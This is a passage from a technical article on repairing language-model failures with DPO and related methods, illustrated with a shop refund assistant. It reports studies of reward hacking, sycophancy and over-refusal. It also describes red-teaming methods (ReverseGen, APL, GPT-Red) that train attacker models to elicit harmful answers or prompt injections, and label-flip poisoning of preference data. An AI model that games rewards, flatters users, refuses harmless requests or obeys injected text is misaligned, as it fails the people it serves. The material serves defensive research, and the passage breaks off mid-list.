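A more serious problem arises if the clean answer is wrong. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven consistency methods on 108 models they had deliberately trained to misbehave. The methods generally reduced reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended) and emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad behaviour causes broader misbehaviour. But they generally increased sycophancy. Depending on the method, only 12% to 42% of runs reduced it.

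Part of their explanation concerns methods that produce several responses and keep the highest-scoring one, such as the one the model is most confident in. These methods can spread a fault or remove it, depending on whether faulty responses score higher or lower. Suppose the shop's assistant wrongly promises a refund in 40% of its replies, and is always more confident when it does. If the team samples three replies and keeps the most confident, it will keep a wrong promise whenever at least one of the three contains one, which happens 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³). If the assistant is always less confident in its wrong promises, the team will keep one only when all three replies are wrong, which happens 6% of the time (0.4³).

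Much of the reduction in the less stable faults came from fine-tuning the models on their own answers without any selection. Selecting and refining answers contributed to the growth in sycophancy, a more stable fault.

Africa and Mani tested the supervised method that reduced sycophancy for Irpan and colleagues, and it too made sycophancy worse more often than better. Their starting models were very different, though, because they had already been trained in a way that produced sycophancy. For a developer with an ordinary model, the sensible precaution is to check the clean answers first and drop every case where they are wrong. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* extends the approach to other internal parts of the model and to further threats, so this check will matter for more kinds of failure.

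### Real failures as rejected responses

In *DharmaOCR*, Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) used real failures as rejected responses in a task outside safety, training small models to transcribe scanned pages in Brazilian Portuguese. Such models sometimes repeat the same words until they reach the output limit. One page that triggers this can take as much computing time as several normal ones.

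Supervised fine-tuning on correct transcriptions improved accuracy but didn't reliably prevent the loops. In one model it raised the loop rate from 0.60% to 3.23% of pages. Cardoso and colleagues therefore added a round of DPO. They ran four of their fine-tuned models on 23,726 pages, which, with the reference transcription, gave five versions of each page and ten possible pairs. A judge model scored every version for completeness, accuracy and format. They kept 49,170 of the about 237,000 possible pairs, retaining looping outputs as rejected responses wherever they could. A model in training was therefore trained against loops from the other models as well as its own.

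Loops became rarer in all five models that went through DPO. On a separate test of 496 pages, one model's loop rate fell from 1.61% (eight pages) to 0.20% (one page). The worst model's rate fell from 16.13% (80 pages) to 4.03% (20 pages), which is firmer evidence because it involves more pages. Transcription quality stayed about the same or improved in four models, but in the fifth it fell from 0.819 to 0.793 on a scale from 0 to 1.

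These pairs mixed outputs from several models, an approach that did badly for safety in *More is Less*. The model needs only a superficial cue to recognise a loop, because loops are easy to spot from the text alone. A cue in the reply's wording doesn't help it judge whether a refund is due, since that depends on the customer's message and the policy.

### How many variants, and where to find them

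A model trained on a single pair for each failure may memorise it, so developers add variants of the prompt. None of these studies establishes how many variants a failure class needs. The nearest evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, who tested the effect of reducing the training data. SecAlign trained on 20% of the data had a much lower attack success rate than StruQ trained on all of it, though more data helped both.

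The range of variants matters as well as the number. SecAlign's training pairs always had the injection at the end of the data. On a larger benchmark with about 9,100 different injections, attacks on the trained Llama3-8B-Instruct succeeded 6.5% of the time when the injection was at the end of the data and 11.0% when it was at the start. Before training, attacks at the start had succeeded less often than attacks at the end. The shop should therefore vary whatever ought not to affect the decision, such as the length of the complaint, its tone and where the customer mentions the date.

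A model can also learn to find variants. *Forewarned is Forearmed* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2024) presents ReverseGen, a method in which one model (the proposer) writes prompts and the target model answers them. Each preference pair has a prompt that made the target fail as the chosen response and a prompt it handled well as the rejected one. DPO on these pairs makes the proposer better at finding failures, and the cycle repeats. Because the pairs train only the proposer, Li and colleagues repaired the target separately, by supervised fine-tuning on the prompts the proposer found. For harmful requests, the target itself wrote the good answers used in this fine-tuning, with an added instruction asking for a safe response.

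With Vicuna-7B as the target, 5.4% of the proposer's prompts drew a harmful response before the proposer learned from failures. That share rose to 22.6%, 76.8% and 87.8% over three rounds. Against Llama-2-7B-chat, the same proposer reached only 8.5%, and a score for how much its prompts differed from earlier ones fell from 35.4 to 2.4, so it had probably settled on a few tricks. A team that uses such a tool should remove near-duplicates, because a large set of variants may contain only a few distinct prompts.

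Training on prompts from the failure-seeking proposers reduced Vicuna's average attack success rate across three test sets from 10.9% to between 0.7% and 0.8%, depending on the proposer. Training on prompts from an ordinary proposer, which had never learned to seek failures, reduced it to 2.2%. Most of the improvement came from training on relevant prompts with safe answers, and searching for failures added a smaller gain. In mathematics, Li and colleagues found only slight differences. The ordinary proposer gave the better result on one benchmark (81.4% against 80.9%), and the failure-seeking one did so on a harder version of it (59.3% against 59.0%).

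### Harmless look-alikes

The shop's first repair trained the assistant only on refusals, and the assistant then refused a refund to a customer who was owed one. The data therefore also needs harmless look-alikes, which are prompts that resemble the failures but call for the opposite response.

The shop can make a look-alike from each failing prompt by changing a single fact. In the complaint about 40 days, it changes the number to 12 and leaves the rest alone. Now the promise of a refund is the chosen response and the refusal is the rejected one. Both pairs can use the same two replies, with small edits to the dates, so that neither the tone nor the word "sorry" shows which reply is better. If the shop refunds defective shoes for a year, the complaint from the customer whose sole came off after 40 days is another good look-alike.

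For prompt injection, the look-alikes are texts that contain instructions as ordinary content, such as a command that the user wants translated. SecAlign's data did not specifically include them. Chen and colleagues checked whether training had harmed the handling of such texts by asking models to rewrite sentences that were themselves instructions. In a sample of 50, training raised the share that the model correctly treated as text to rewrite from 16% to 52%.

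Irpan and colleagues left look-alikes out of their jailbreak data to compare the training methods in isolation. They describe adding look-alikes as standard practice and expect the right mixture to deal with the extra refusals, but they did not test this.

### Wrong and malicious labels

A preference pair with swapped labels trains the model to make the mistake. The easiest protection is to check labels with a rule where one exists. For example, the shop can tell whether a purchase is more than 30 days old by subtracting dates, without using a judge model.

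If the team needs a judge, people should check its work on hard cases. Irpan and colleagues themselves labelled 184 responses to prompts on which the judge had rated two similar models differently. They agreed with the judge on 91% of decisions about harmful compliance but only 79% of those about refusing harmless requests. Cardoso and colleagues tried two judges for their transcriptions, had people review the scores and explanations, and kept the more reliable one.

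Some errors will remain, and several variants of DPO try to limit the damage. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes Robust DPO, which assumes that each label has the same known probability ε of being wrong. If L is the ordinary DPO loss for a pair as labelled and L′ the loss with the labels swapped, the corrected loss is

((1 − ε)L − εL′) / (1 − 2ε)

The correction works on average. A label is wrong with probability ε, and when it is, L and L′ are swapped. Averaging over right and wrong labels, weighted by their probabilities, cancels the L′ terms and leaves the loss for the correct label. The formula reduces to ordinary DPO when ε is 0. If ε is 0.5, the denominator is zero and the labels are random, so there is nothing to learn from them. According to the guide, most real labelling error is between 5% and 20%.

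A constant error rate is often unrealistic. The shop's judge may be almost perfect on plain questions and poor on sarcastic complaints. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) lets the probability of a wrong label vary from example to example. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives less weight to pairs that look unreliable and can reverse a label. In simulations with clear-cut errors, one setting reversed 27% to 85% of the wrong labels, with more reversals as the errors became more obvious. It discarded at most 0.05% of the correct labels. The method's estimates were much more accurate than ordinary DPO's, but only slightly more so than the constant-rate correction's. All the methods were tuned on clean data, so a team that wants to use them should first set aside some pairs that people have checked carefully.

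Deliberate attacks are harder to correct, because an attacker picks the labels that do the most damage. If the shop built pairs from customers' ratings, a group of customers could mark every wrongly promised refund as the better reply. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) propose removing the K pairs with the greatest impact on training, or giving them less weight. For a simplified form of DPO, they prove limits on how far an attacker who flips at most K labels can shift the result. The defence also removes or weakens honest pairs, an effect their analysis counts separately. Some of those pairs may be rare failures that the team set out to repair, so someone should read the removed pairs before discarding them.

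## What preference optimisation changes in the model

Preference optimisation uses the pairs to change the model's weights. DPO does this by minimising a loss, a number that falls towards zero as the good response in a pair becomes more likely relative to the bad one. The loss depends only on this relative change, so it can fall even when the good response becomes less likely, as long as the bad response's probability falls by a larger factor.

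### The DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, define the loss for one pair as

L = −log σ(m)

m = β × [log(π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x))]

As before, x is the prompt, y_w the chosen response and y_l the rejected one. The other symbols are:

- π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives the response y to the prompt x, and θ stands for its weights. For a whole reply this probability is tiny, because it is the product of the probabilities of every word or piece of a word in it.
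- π_ref(y|x) is the same probability for the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before this training.
- β is a positive number that the developer chooses.
- σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^−m) converts the margin m into a number between 0 and 1. All logarithms are natural.

The first logarithm in the margin measures how much more likely the chosen response has become since training began, and the second measures the same change for the rejected response. The two models are identical at the start, so the margin is 0 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.693.

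Suppose β = 0.1, and training raises the log-probability of the shop's correct reply by 2 and lowers that of the reply wrongly promising a refund by 20. The margin is then 0.1 × (2 + 20) = 2.2, and the loss is about 0.105.

Even then, the wrong reply may be more likely than the correct one. If the promise started out e^30 times as likely as the correct reply, training has reduced that ratio by a factor of e^22, and the promise is still about 3,000 (e^8) times as likely. The loss is 0.105 whatever the starting ratio, because it measures change from the reference model.

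The formula comes from the older method of reinforcement learning with a reward model, which maximises the reward r minus a penalty of β times the KL divergence from the reference model. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. The optimal solution gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) × e^(r/β). Rafailov and colleagues rearranged this to express the reward through the model's own probabilities, as β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. They combined it with the standard assumption that people prefer one response to another with probability σ(difference in reward). The prompt term cancels in the difference, leaving σ(m), so DPO needs no separate reward model.

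### Beta and the pairs that weigh most

A high β keeps the model close to the reference model. With β = 0.1, the changes in the two log-probabilities must differ by 22 to reach a margin of 2.2. With β = 0.5, a difference of 4.4 is enough, so training settles after a smaller change.

Each training step pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down, with a strength proportional to σ(−m), where m is the pair's margin. This weight starts at 0.5. It falls to about 0.10 for a pair whose margin has grown to 2.2 and rises to about 0.90 for a pair that has moved the wrong way, to −2.2, so the second pair counts nine times as much as the first. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate.

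The weighting suits repair work because failures that training has not yet fixed get most of the weight. However, it also gives more weight to pairs with swapped labels, because their margins turn negative as the other pairs move the model towards the right answer.

### When the good answer becomes less likely too

Suppose instead that the log-probability of the correct reply falls by 10 and that of the wrong promise falls by 32. The margin is 0.1 × (−10 + 32) = 2.2 and the loss is again 0.105. But the correct reply is about 22,000 times less likely than before. Probabilities add up to one, so other responses have become more likely, and the loss does not show which ones.

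In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement. It is harmless if the probability moves to equally good replies, such as the same refusal in other words, but they showed that the probability can also move to replies with the opposite meaning. In their simplest experiment, they trained small models on a single prompt that asks whether the model agrees with a statement, using one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most.

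They then trained two models only to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to every request, and a judge model marked refusals as better than compliance. For more than 70% of the requests, both responses were refusals, so a reward model decided which to label as chosen. After DPO, Gemma-2B-IT refused 54.8% of the training requests, down from 80.5%, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 33.4%, down from 74.4%. Refusals fell by similar amounts on requests kept out of training.

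The cause was pairs whose two responses were too similar. The model represents two refusals in much the same way, so lowering the probability of one also lowers the probability of the other. Training only on pairs of refusals lowered the refusal rate about as much as training on the full dataset, and so did training only on pairs in which both responses complied.

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes a second cause, the "squeezing effect", in which lowering the probability of an already unlikely response concentrates probability on whatever output was already most likely. The chosen response can lose probability too. The effect grows during training as the rejected response becomes less likely. This is a reason to stop training early and to use rejected responses that the model actually produces.

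### Remedies for displacement

Razin and colleagues got the best results from choosing pairs more carefully. They scored the similarity of each pair as

⟨H_w, H_l⟩ − ‖H_w‖²

Here H_w is the sum of the model's internal vectors across the chosen response, and H_l is the same sum for the rejected one. The first term is large when the two sums point in a similar direction. On a public preference dataset, the probability of the chosen response fell more in groups of pairs with higher scores. The number of characters that differed between the two responses did not predict how much it fell.

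In the refusal experiment, training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised the refusal rate. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but keeping more made refusals fall again. Adding a supervised term, which directly rewards the model for making the chosen response likely, also prevented the drop but raised refusals less. Human-labelled pairs from a range of models caused no displacement.

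The shop should discard any pair in which both replies make the same refund decision. The replies in the remaining pairs can still be similar in tone and length, which keeps the model from learning a superficial cue.

Other researchers have changed the loss. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) trace displacement to the KL penalty. They prove that DPO has the same loss as a flawed problem whose penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. If some response outside the dataset is at least as good, every optimal solution to that problem lowers the probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected response to at most 1/e (about 37%) of their original values. Their alternative, SquaredPO, divides β by the ratio π_θ/π_ref separately for each response, so the penalty gets stronger as a response becomes less likely.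 It reduced displacement and performed about as well as DPO in tests that trained one model to summarise Reddit posts.

*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes much of the displacement to a few outlying words or word pieces whose probability collapses, and adds a term to limit these outliers. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) treats pairs with small margins separately. It also notes that DPO has tended to harm performance in mathematics and reasoning, where few responses are correct and displaced probability can easily end up on a wrong one.

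Keeping the chosen response likely doesn't protect everything else. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained a model with four billion parameters on pairs about company filings, using DPO with a supervised term. The probability of the chosen responses stayed almost level, and at least 96% of the margin came from pushing down the rejected ones. Yuan then tested three tasks, each over eight training runs:

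| Task | In the training pairs? | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting three facts from a passage | No | 97.5% | 97.0% |
| Writing a structured command for a tool | Yes | 98.8% | 95.2% |
| Sorting a question into one of five categories | No | 93.8% | 63.6% |

Most of the pairs rewarded long analytical answers, but the sorting task requires only a label. Midway through training, the model often gave labels that were not on the list. The mismatch in format may explain the damage, but three tasks are too few to establish that. Yuan also did not run a version without the supervised term, so the study can't show whether lowering the probability of the rejected responses caused the damage.

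Variants of DPO have a weak record in direct comparisons with plain DPO. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics using plain DPO and 19 variants, with five runs of each. No variant was significantly better than plain DPO after correction for the number of comparisons. ORPO and DPOP scored about four points higher than DPO's 49.8%, and five runs each may have been too few to detect a real but modest benefit. Li measured accuracy in mathematics, which is weak evidence of whether a variant prevents lost refusals.

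A team can protect itself without settling this question. It can track the log-probability of the chosen responses during training and, if that falls, sample some replies to see what the model now produces instead.

### Is it enough to imitate good answers?

Supervised fine-tuning on the good answers alone avoids the push that causes displacement, but it may leave the bad answer probable. *ORPO* (2024) fine-tuned a small model, OPT-350M, on only the chosen responses from a preference dataset. The log-probability of the rejected responses also rose, and sometimes ended up higher than that of the chosen ones. Both responses answer the same prompt in similar language, and nothing in supervised fine-tuning penalises the rejected one. Consistent with this, SecAlign lowered the log-probability of rejected responses much more than StruQ did.

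The argument is weaker than it looks, because the log-probability of one particular text is a poor measure of how often a model misbehaves. If fine-tuning makes the assistant correctly refuse the refund in 95% of its replies to a complaint, all the wrong replies together make up only 5%, whatever has happened to the probability of the wording in the dataset. Imitation also works well in practice for some failures. In experiments by Irpan and colleagues, it reduced compliance with jailbreaks slightly more than DPO did.

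Fixing other failures does seem to require the bad example. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) tests for advice in which warmth towards the user gets in the way of what the user needs. In one group of cases, OLMo-2 7B failed 52.3% of the time both before and after supervised fine-tuning, and 13.8% of the time after DPO. Another kind of failure fell mostly during supervised fine-tuning, probably because the model was learning to follow instructions. The two stages came one after the other and used different data, so this is not a clean comparison of methods. Still, promising refunds out of sympathy looks more like the first kind of failure.

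*Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) compares DPO and supervised fine-tuning more fairly, because both methods used the same pairs and training budget to fit models to the preferences of particular groups. DPO improved the fit more in 83% of 52 cases. Supervised fine-tuning made answers more direct in all 52 cases, by over a point on a five-point scale, whereas DPO left the style close to the original. A shop that wants to correct one decision and keep its assistant's style would prefer DPO's result.

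Rejected responses may also help the model on unfamiliar prompts. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates DPO's push towards chosen responses from its push away from rejected ones. The push away had no clear effect of its own on where the model ended up on familiar inputs, but it affected results on unfamiliar ones late in training. The study suggests, but does not prove, that this contributes to DPO's advantage in generalising.

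### No search for the worst input

DPO minimises the average loss over the prompts in the dataset. Wang, Ali and colleagues (2025) argue in *A-IPO* that this leaves models open to attack, because the loss has "no inner maximization over perturbations of x". Unlike the min-max method from image recognition, DPO does not search for the rewording of a prompt on which the model does worst.

A model can have a low average loss and still fail badly on a few prompts. Suppose 99% of prompts have a loss of 0.05 and 1% have a loss of 5, which means a margin of about −5. The average is just under 0.1, which is lower than for a model with a loss of 0.105 on every prompt, even though the first model fails badly on one prompt in a hundred.

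The objection is correct about the loss, but in a repair loop, red teaming and adaptive tests find the bad prompts. The team adds these to the dataset, and DPO gives extra weight to those the model still gets wrong. SecAlign became robust to many injections with ordinary DPO because its prompts contained injections. The protection therefore depends on how well the search covers possible attacks, and DPO cannot compensate for a kind of attack missing from the dataset.

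*A-IPO*'s remedy is to infer the user's intention and reward responses that match it. This raised the rate of successful defence by up to 52.2 points on a benchmark its developers built. The method doesn't resolve their own objection, though, because it doesn't search over rewordings either.

### CoIPO: comparing prompts instead of responses

DPO compares two responses to one prompt. CoIPO, the method introduced in *Towards Self-Robust LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), instead keeps one correct answer fixed and compares three prompts: a clean one, a noisy version of it, and a clean prompt for an unrelated task. In the shop, these could be a tidy complaint about 40-day-old shoes, the same complaint full of typing errors, and a question about delivery times.

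The model reads each prompt followed by the correct answer, and at every point in the answer it assigns probabilities to what comes next. Call these distributions P_clean, P_noisy and P_other. The loss is

KL(P_noisy ‖ P_clean) − KL(P_noisy ‖ P_other)

summed over the answer. Minimising it makes the model treat the noisy prompt like the clean one and unlike the unrelated one.

Yang and colleagues built their training data from 25 sets of language tasks with definite answers, randomly damaging the prompts by changing characters, swapping words or altering whole sentences. They tested on five datasets with the same broad kinds of damage. They compared their method with supervised fine-tuning on noisy prompts with correct answers, and with COIN, an earlier method that also contrasts prompts. The following table shows percentage accuracy for two models with seven billion parameters. The noisy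 figures are averages over four kinds of damage.

| Training | Llama, clean | Llama, noisy | Qwen2.5, clean | Qwen2.5, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1 | 44.5 | 75.3 | 71.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 57.3 | 54.1 | 77.9 | 76.6 |
| COIN | 61.9 | 57.8 | 82.9 | 81.1 |
| CoIPO | 67.0 | 63.1 | 83.9 | 83.3 |

CoIPO has the highest accuracy in every column, but much of the gain is general accuracy rather than robustness to noise. On Llama, it beats supervised fine-tuning by 9.7 points on clean prompts and 9.0 on noisy ones, so its accuracy falls slightly more under noise than that of supervised fine-tuning. On Qwen2.5, its advantage grows under noise, from 5.9 points to 6.8.

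CoIPO's advantage over supervised fine-tuning also shrinks as models get larger. Averaged over clean and noisy prompts, it was 6.6 points for the Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, 4.1 for the 14-billion model and 1.0 for the 72-billion model. Effects on other skills were mixed. The 7-billion model improved from 70.1% to 74.4% on school mathematics but fell from 35.6% to 32.8% on a programming test, while the two larger models improved on both.

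These tests cover noisy prompts with a single right answer, not jailbreaks or injections, where the added text is meant to change what the model does. A team should exclude from the training data any pair of prompts in which the noise changes the right answer. For example, if a typing error turns 40 days into 4, the shop owes a refund, but CoIPO would train the assistant to refuse it.

### Choosing between the training methods

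Reinforcement learning is the third option, besides DPO and supervised fine-tuning. A common version, GRPO, compares several of the model's responses to the same prompt and makes the better ones more likely.

| | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data for each failure | A prompt and a good response | A prompt, a good response and a bad one | A prompt and a reliable way to score any response |
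| Cost | Lowest | Low, plus the reference model's probabilities | Highest, because the model keeps writing responses |
| Main danger | A broad change in style | Displacement, or learning a superficial cue | Collapse, or exploiting faults in the scorer |
| Suitable failures | Missing skill or wrong format | A recurring wrong response that competes with a right one | Tasks with many good solutions and a checkable result |

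In Li's comparison, reinforcement learning beat the other methods only on the larger of two models. On that model, with 1.5 billion parameters, it took about six times as long as supervised fine-tuning and reached 58.0% on school mathematics, against 54.4% for supervised fine-tuning and 49.1% for DPO. On the model with 0.5 billion parameters, it used about 46 times the resources of the other methods and did slightly worse than the best of them.

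That ranking did not hold for a larger model. At seven billion parameters, DPO reached 83.9% and supervised fine-tuning only 76.4%, barely above the 75.8% the model scored before training. (Li did not test reinforcement learning at that size.) Part of the gap arose because the fine-tuned model gave some correct answers in a format that the strict scoring rejected. A team should therefore compare methods on the model it will release, because the ranking can differ on a smaller one.

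Li found almost no change on three general reasoning tests with any of his methods, while Yuan's model lost 30 points on one narrow task. The studies differ in too many ways for us to explain the gap. But general tests can miss the kind of damage Yuan found, so the shop should also test narrow tasks, such as sorting messages by department.

DPO is usually more stable than reinforcement learning, but not always. Two runs at three billion parameters, differing only in their random seed, scored 16.5% and 12.4%. One version of reinforcement learning left the smallest model with an accuracy of 0.15%. Switching to reinforcement learning doesn't remove displacement. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) found that under GRPO the probability of correct responses often rose only marginally or even fell. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization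 Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) links the same effect to training collapse in agents that use search tools, and again finds that it is worse when correct and incorrect responses are similar.

Reinforcement learning has one advantage over ordinary DPO, because it scores the model's current outputs, while DPO's pairs stay fixed as the model changes. Ko, Dingliwal and colleagues (2025) warn in *SeRA* that the model can overfit to these old pairs and to irrelevant features like length. Their method keeps the pairs with the largest margins and adds new ones from the updated model, scored by how much their probability has changed from the reference model. This worked well for general preferences, but a repair team should be careful about discarding pairs with small margins. A small margin may mean that the pair is ambiguous, or that it captures the failure the team is trying to fix.

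DPO is a sensible first choice for the refund complaints because the assistant's own replies already supply both the preferred and the rejected reply in each pair. Reinforcement learning might be worth the effort if the assistant also had to issue refunds in the order database, where a program can check the result and several sequences of steps are equally good.

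## Repeated rounds of testing and re-tuning

The preference pairs from a first round of repair record the old model's mistakes. After training, the shop's assistant mostly stops making the refund promises found in those pairs, but the pairs don't cover any new mistakes it makes. In a second round, developers collect replies from the new model, label them and train again. They also repeat the search for attacks, because a model can learn to resist every attack on a fixed list and still fail against others.

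### Why one round is rarely enough

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, give a small example of how a set of pairs runs out of information. Suppose a model has three possible replies to a prompt. Before training it gives the first half the time, the second half the time and the third never. The only pair prefers the first reply to the second. If the trained model gives the first reply with probability a and the second with probability b, the DPO loss is

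log(1 + (b/a)^β)

The loss reaches its minimum when b is zero, whatever a is. A model that gives the first reply 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time therefore has the minimum loss. More training on the same pair can't correct this, because the pair contains no information about the third reply. A second round would produce that information, since about nine in ten new samples will be the third reply and someone will have to label it.

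Fixed lists of attacks lose their usefulness in a similar way. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model, includes a test of known prompt injections hidden in the output of connectors, which link a model to services such as email. GPT-5.1 resisted 64.9% of them, GPT-5.2 97.1% and GPT-5.4 99.8%. OpenAI then wrote stronger attacks in largely the same format for web search and function calling, and GPT-5.4 resisted only 69.7% of those. Its near-perfect score on the known attacks was a poor predictor of its score on the stronger ones, though this doesn't prove that it had memorised the known attacks.

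### Early multi-round methods

Multi-round automatic red-teaming (MART; Ge et al., 2023) trains an attacking model and a target model in turn, using reward models to judge the results. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) places MART among early methods that either did not train the attacker or trained it on narrow goals in few settings.

In 2024, Xu and colleagues tested repeated DPO on Llama-2-7B, using a public dataset of safe and unsafe answers. After one round of training on the dataset's own pairs, the model gave safe responses 71.8% of the time. They then had the model write new responses, labelled these with a reward model, trained on them, and repeated the process with the latest model. The safety rates for the four rounds were 86.7%, 99.7%, 99.9% and 99.9%.

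Some of that gain did not require new rounds. A single round on the original pairs, excluding those whose responses were both safe or both unsafe, reached 95.8%. Helpfulness also fell. On a scale where the model released with the dataset scores zero, it was −1.62 after one round on all the original pairs and −2.96 after four rounds on new ones. PPO, an older reinforcement learning method, scored +1.69 with a safety rate of 99.5%.

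Repeated DPO did badly at programming. On a set of competition problems, a 34-billion-parameter model solved 15.2% after supervised fine-tuning, 3.2% after repeated DPO and 22.4% after PPO. Wrong labels probably don't explain the drop, because the labels came from running the programs against test cases.

### Adversarial preference learning

Repeated DPO refreshes the responses. Adversarial preference learning (APL), the method of Wang and colleagues, refreshes the prompts instead. It trains an attacker, which rewrites prompts, against a defender, which is the model under repair. Both start as copies of the same model, and each of the 30 rounds has five steps:

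1. Draw 1,024 preference pairs from a public dataset about harmful requests.
2. Have the attacker write eight rewordings of each prompt.
3. Score each rewording by how far it tips the defender towards the rejected response.
4. Train the attacker with DPO. Here the original prompt is the input, the highest-scoring rewording is the chosen output and the lowest-scoring one is the rejected output.
5. Train the defender with DPO on the two original responses, with the highest-scoring rewording as the prompt.

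The score of a rewording x′ is

R(x′) = log(π_def(y_l|x′) / π_def(y_w|x′)) − α × log(π_ref(y_l|x′) / π_ref(y_w|x′))

π_def stands for the defender's probabilities and π_ref for those of the reference model. The first term is large when the defender favours the rejected response. The second subtracts a fraction α of the same quantity for the reference model, so a rewording earns less if it would have misled the original model too.

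Suppose α is 0.2 and one rewording gives a logarithm of 3 for the defender and 5 for the reference model. Its score is 3 − 0.2 × 5 = 2. Another rewording gives 2.5 and 1, so its score is 2.5 − 0.2 × 1 = 2.3. The second rewording scores higher, although the first affects the defender more, because the second exposes a weakness more specific to the current model.

With α = 1, the score equals −m/β, where m is the DPO margin. The attacker would then search for the prompt with the highest DPO loss, which is the inner search that plain DPO lacks. Wang and colleagues tried six values of α and measured how often GPT-4o judged the trained model's response less harmful than the original model's. The worst result was 65%, with α = 1, and the best was 83%, with α = 0.2. But each percentage comes from only 60 prompts, and the values on either side of 0.2 both gave 72%, so the high result at 0.2 may be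 partly luck.

The score uses only the probabilities of two existing texts, so there is no judge of responses for the attacker to exploit. In a variant of APL, a reward model scored the attacks instead, and the trained defender did worse on three of the four attack tests. The variant's attacker had also fallen into predictable patterns.

APL never changes the chosen and rejected responses, so if the defender starts making a new mistake in its own responses, that mistake doesn't enter the data. Repeated DPO avoids this problem. APL also doesn't check whether a rewording has changed the request so much that the chosen response no longer fits it.

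#### Results

Wang and colleagues compared APL with plain DPO and with a version of APL with a fixed attacker. They measured attack success on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, using four attack methods: the plain request, a rewrite by another model, a rewrite guided by examples of successful attacks, and an automatic search for extra text to append. The last column shows refusals on XSTest, a test for over-refusal. All figures are percentages.

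| Model and training | Plain | Rewrite | Rewrite with examples | Searched text | XSTest refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, before | 56.3 | 46.3 | 43.8 | 67.5 | 20.0 |
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 32.5 | 33.0 | 33.8 | 58.8 | 29.3 |
| Mistral-7B, fixed attacker | 31.3 | 30.5 | 37.5 | 55.0 | 31.6 |
| Mistral-7B, APL | 11.3 | 16.0 | 23.8 | 41.3 | 40.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, before | 7.5 | 14.0 | 17.5 | 16.3 | 44.0 |
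| Llama-3-8B, DPO | 6.3 | 11.8 | 15.0 | 16.3 | 45.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, fixed attacker | 6.3 | 12.8 | 13.8 | 13.8 | 44.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, APL | 6.3 | 11.0 | 6.3 | 13.8 | 45.6 |

On Mistral-7B, training against a fixed attacker was hardly better than plain DPO, and most of the improvement came from training the attacker as well. This is the study's best evidence for repeated rounds. The comparison with plain DPO is harder to interpret because the DPO run used a β of 0.1, while the fixed-attacker run and the best APL run both used 0.01, which lets the model move much further from its starting point.

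Llama-3-8B had already had extensive safety training, and APL had much less to fix. The attack success rate fell by about one percentage point for plain requests and by 2.5 points for searched text. The only large drop was for rewrites guided by examples, from 17.5% to 6.3%.

#### Did the model stay useful?

Wang and colleagues write that APL keeps the model's usefulness competitive. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 general questions, Mistral-7B's score fell from 6.78 to 6.59. In a length-corrected comparison of answers to ordinary requests, a judge preferred the trained model to the original 46.5% of the time. These losses are small, but such tests contain few harmless requests that look harmful, so they would mostly miss over-refusal.

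XSTest is designed to catch over-refusal. Wang and colleagues report that the refusal rate on its 250 harmless prompts rose from 20.0% to 40.9%. This suggests that the model stayed useful only for requests that don't resemble harmful ones. A model that refuses two in five borderline but harmless questions would be a poor assistant for a pharmacist or a locksmith.

The real increase in false refusals may be smaller, because the percentages don't fit 250 prompts. A score of 40.89% would mean 102.2 refusals out of 250. It does fit 184 refusals out of 450, and nearly all the other XSTest scores also correspond to whole numbers out of 450. The full XSTest collection has 450 prompts, including 200 unsafe ones that a model should refuse. If the scores cover all 450, some of the extra refusals were correct. Llama-3-8B's 44% would then be 198 refusals, roughly what a model would get by refusing the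 unsafe prompts and little else. Wang and colleagues do list more false refusals among APL's limitations, but the published number is not a reliable measure of the increase.

APL's training data does little to discourage over-refusal in the defender, since every prompt is a rewording chosen because it draws out a bad response. As in the shop's first repair, each round should include harmless look-alikes, such as the complaint on day 12.

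### GPT-Red

OpenAI runs the same loop on a much larger scale, with reinforcement learning in place of preference pairs. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an automated red-teamer that the company used to protect its browser agent. In July 2026, OpenAI presented GPT-Red, a stronger attacker trained mainly to find prompt injections. Wallace and colleagues built it from GPT-5.5, using about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. OpenAI uses it only internally.

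GPT-Red learns through self-play, in which attacker and defender train against each other:

1. Pick a task, such as answering a question from a set of emails, and a defender to carry it out.
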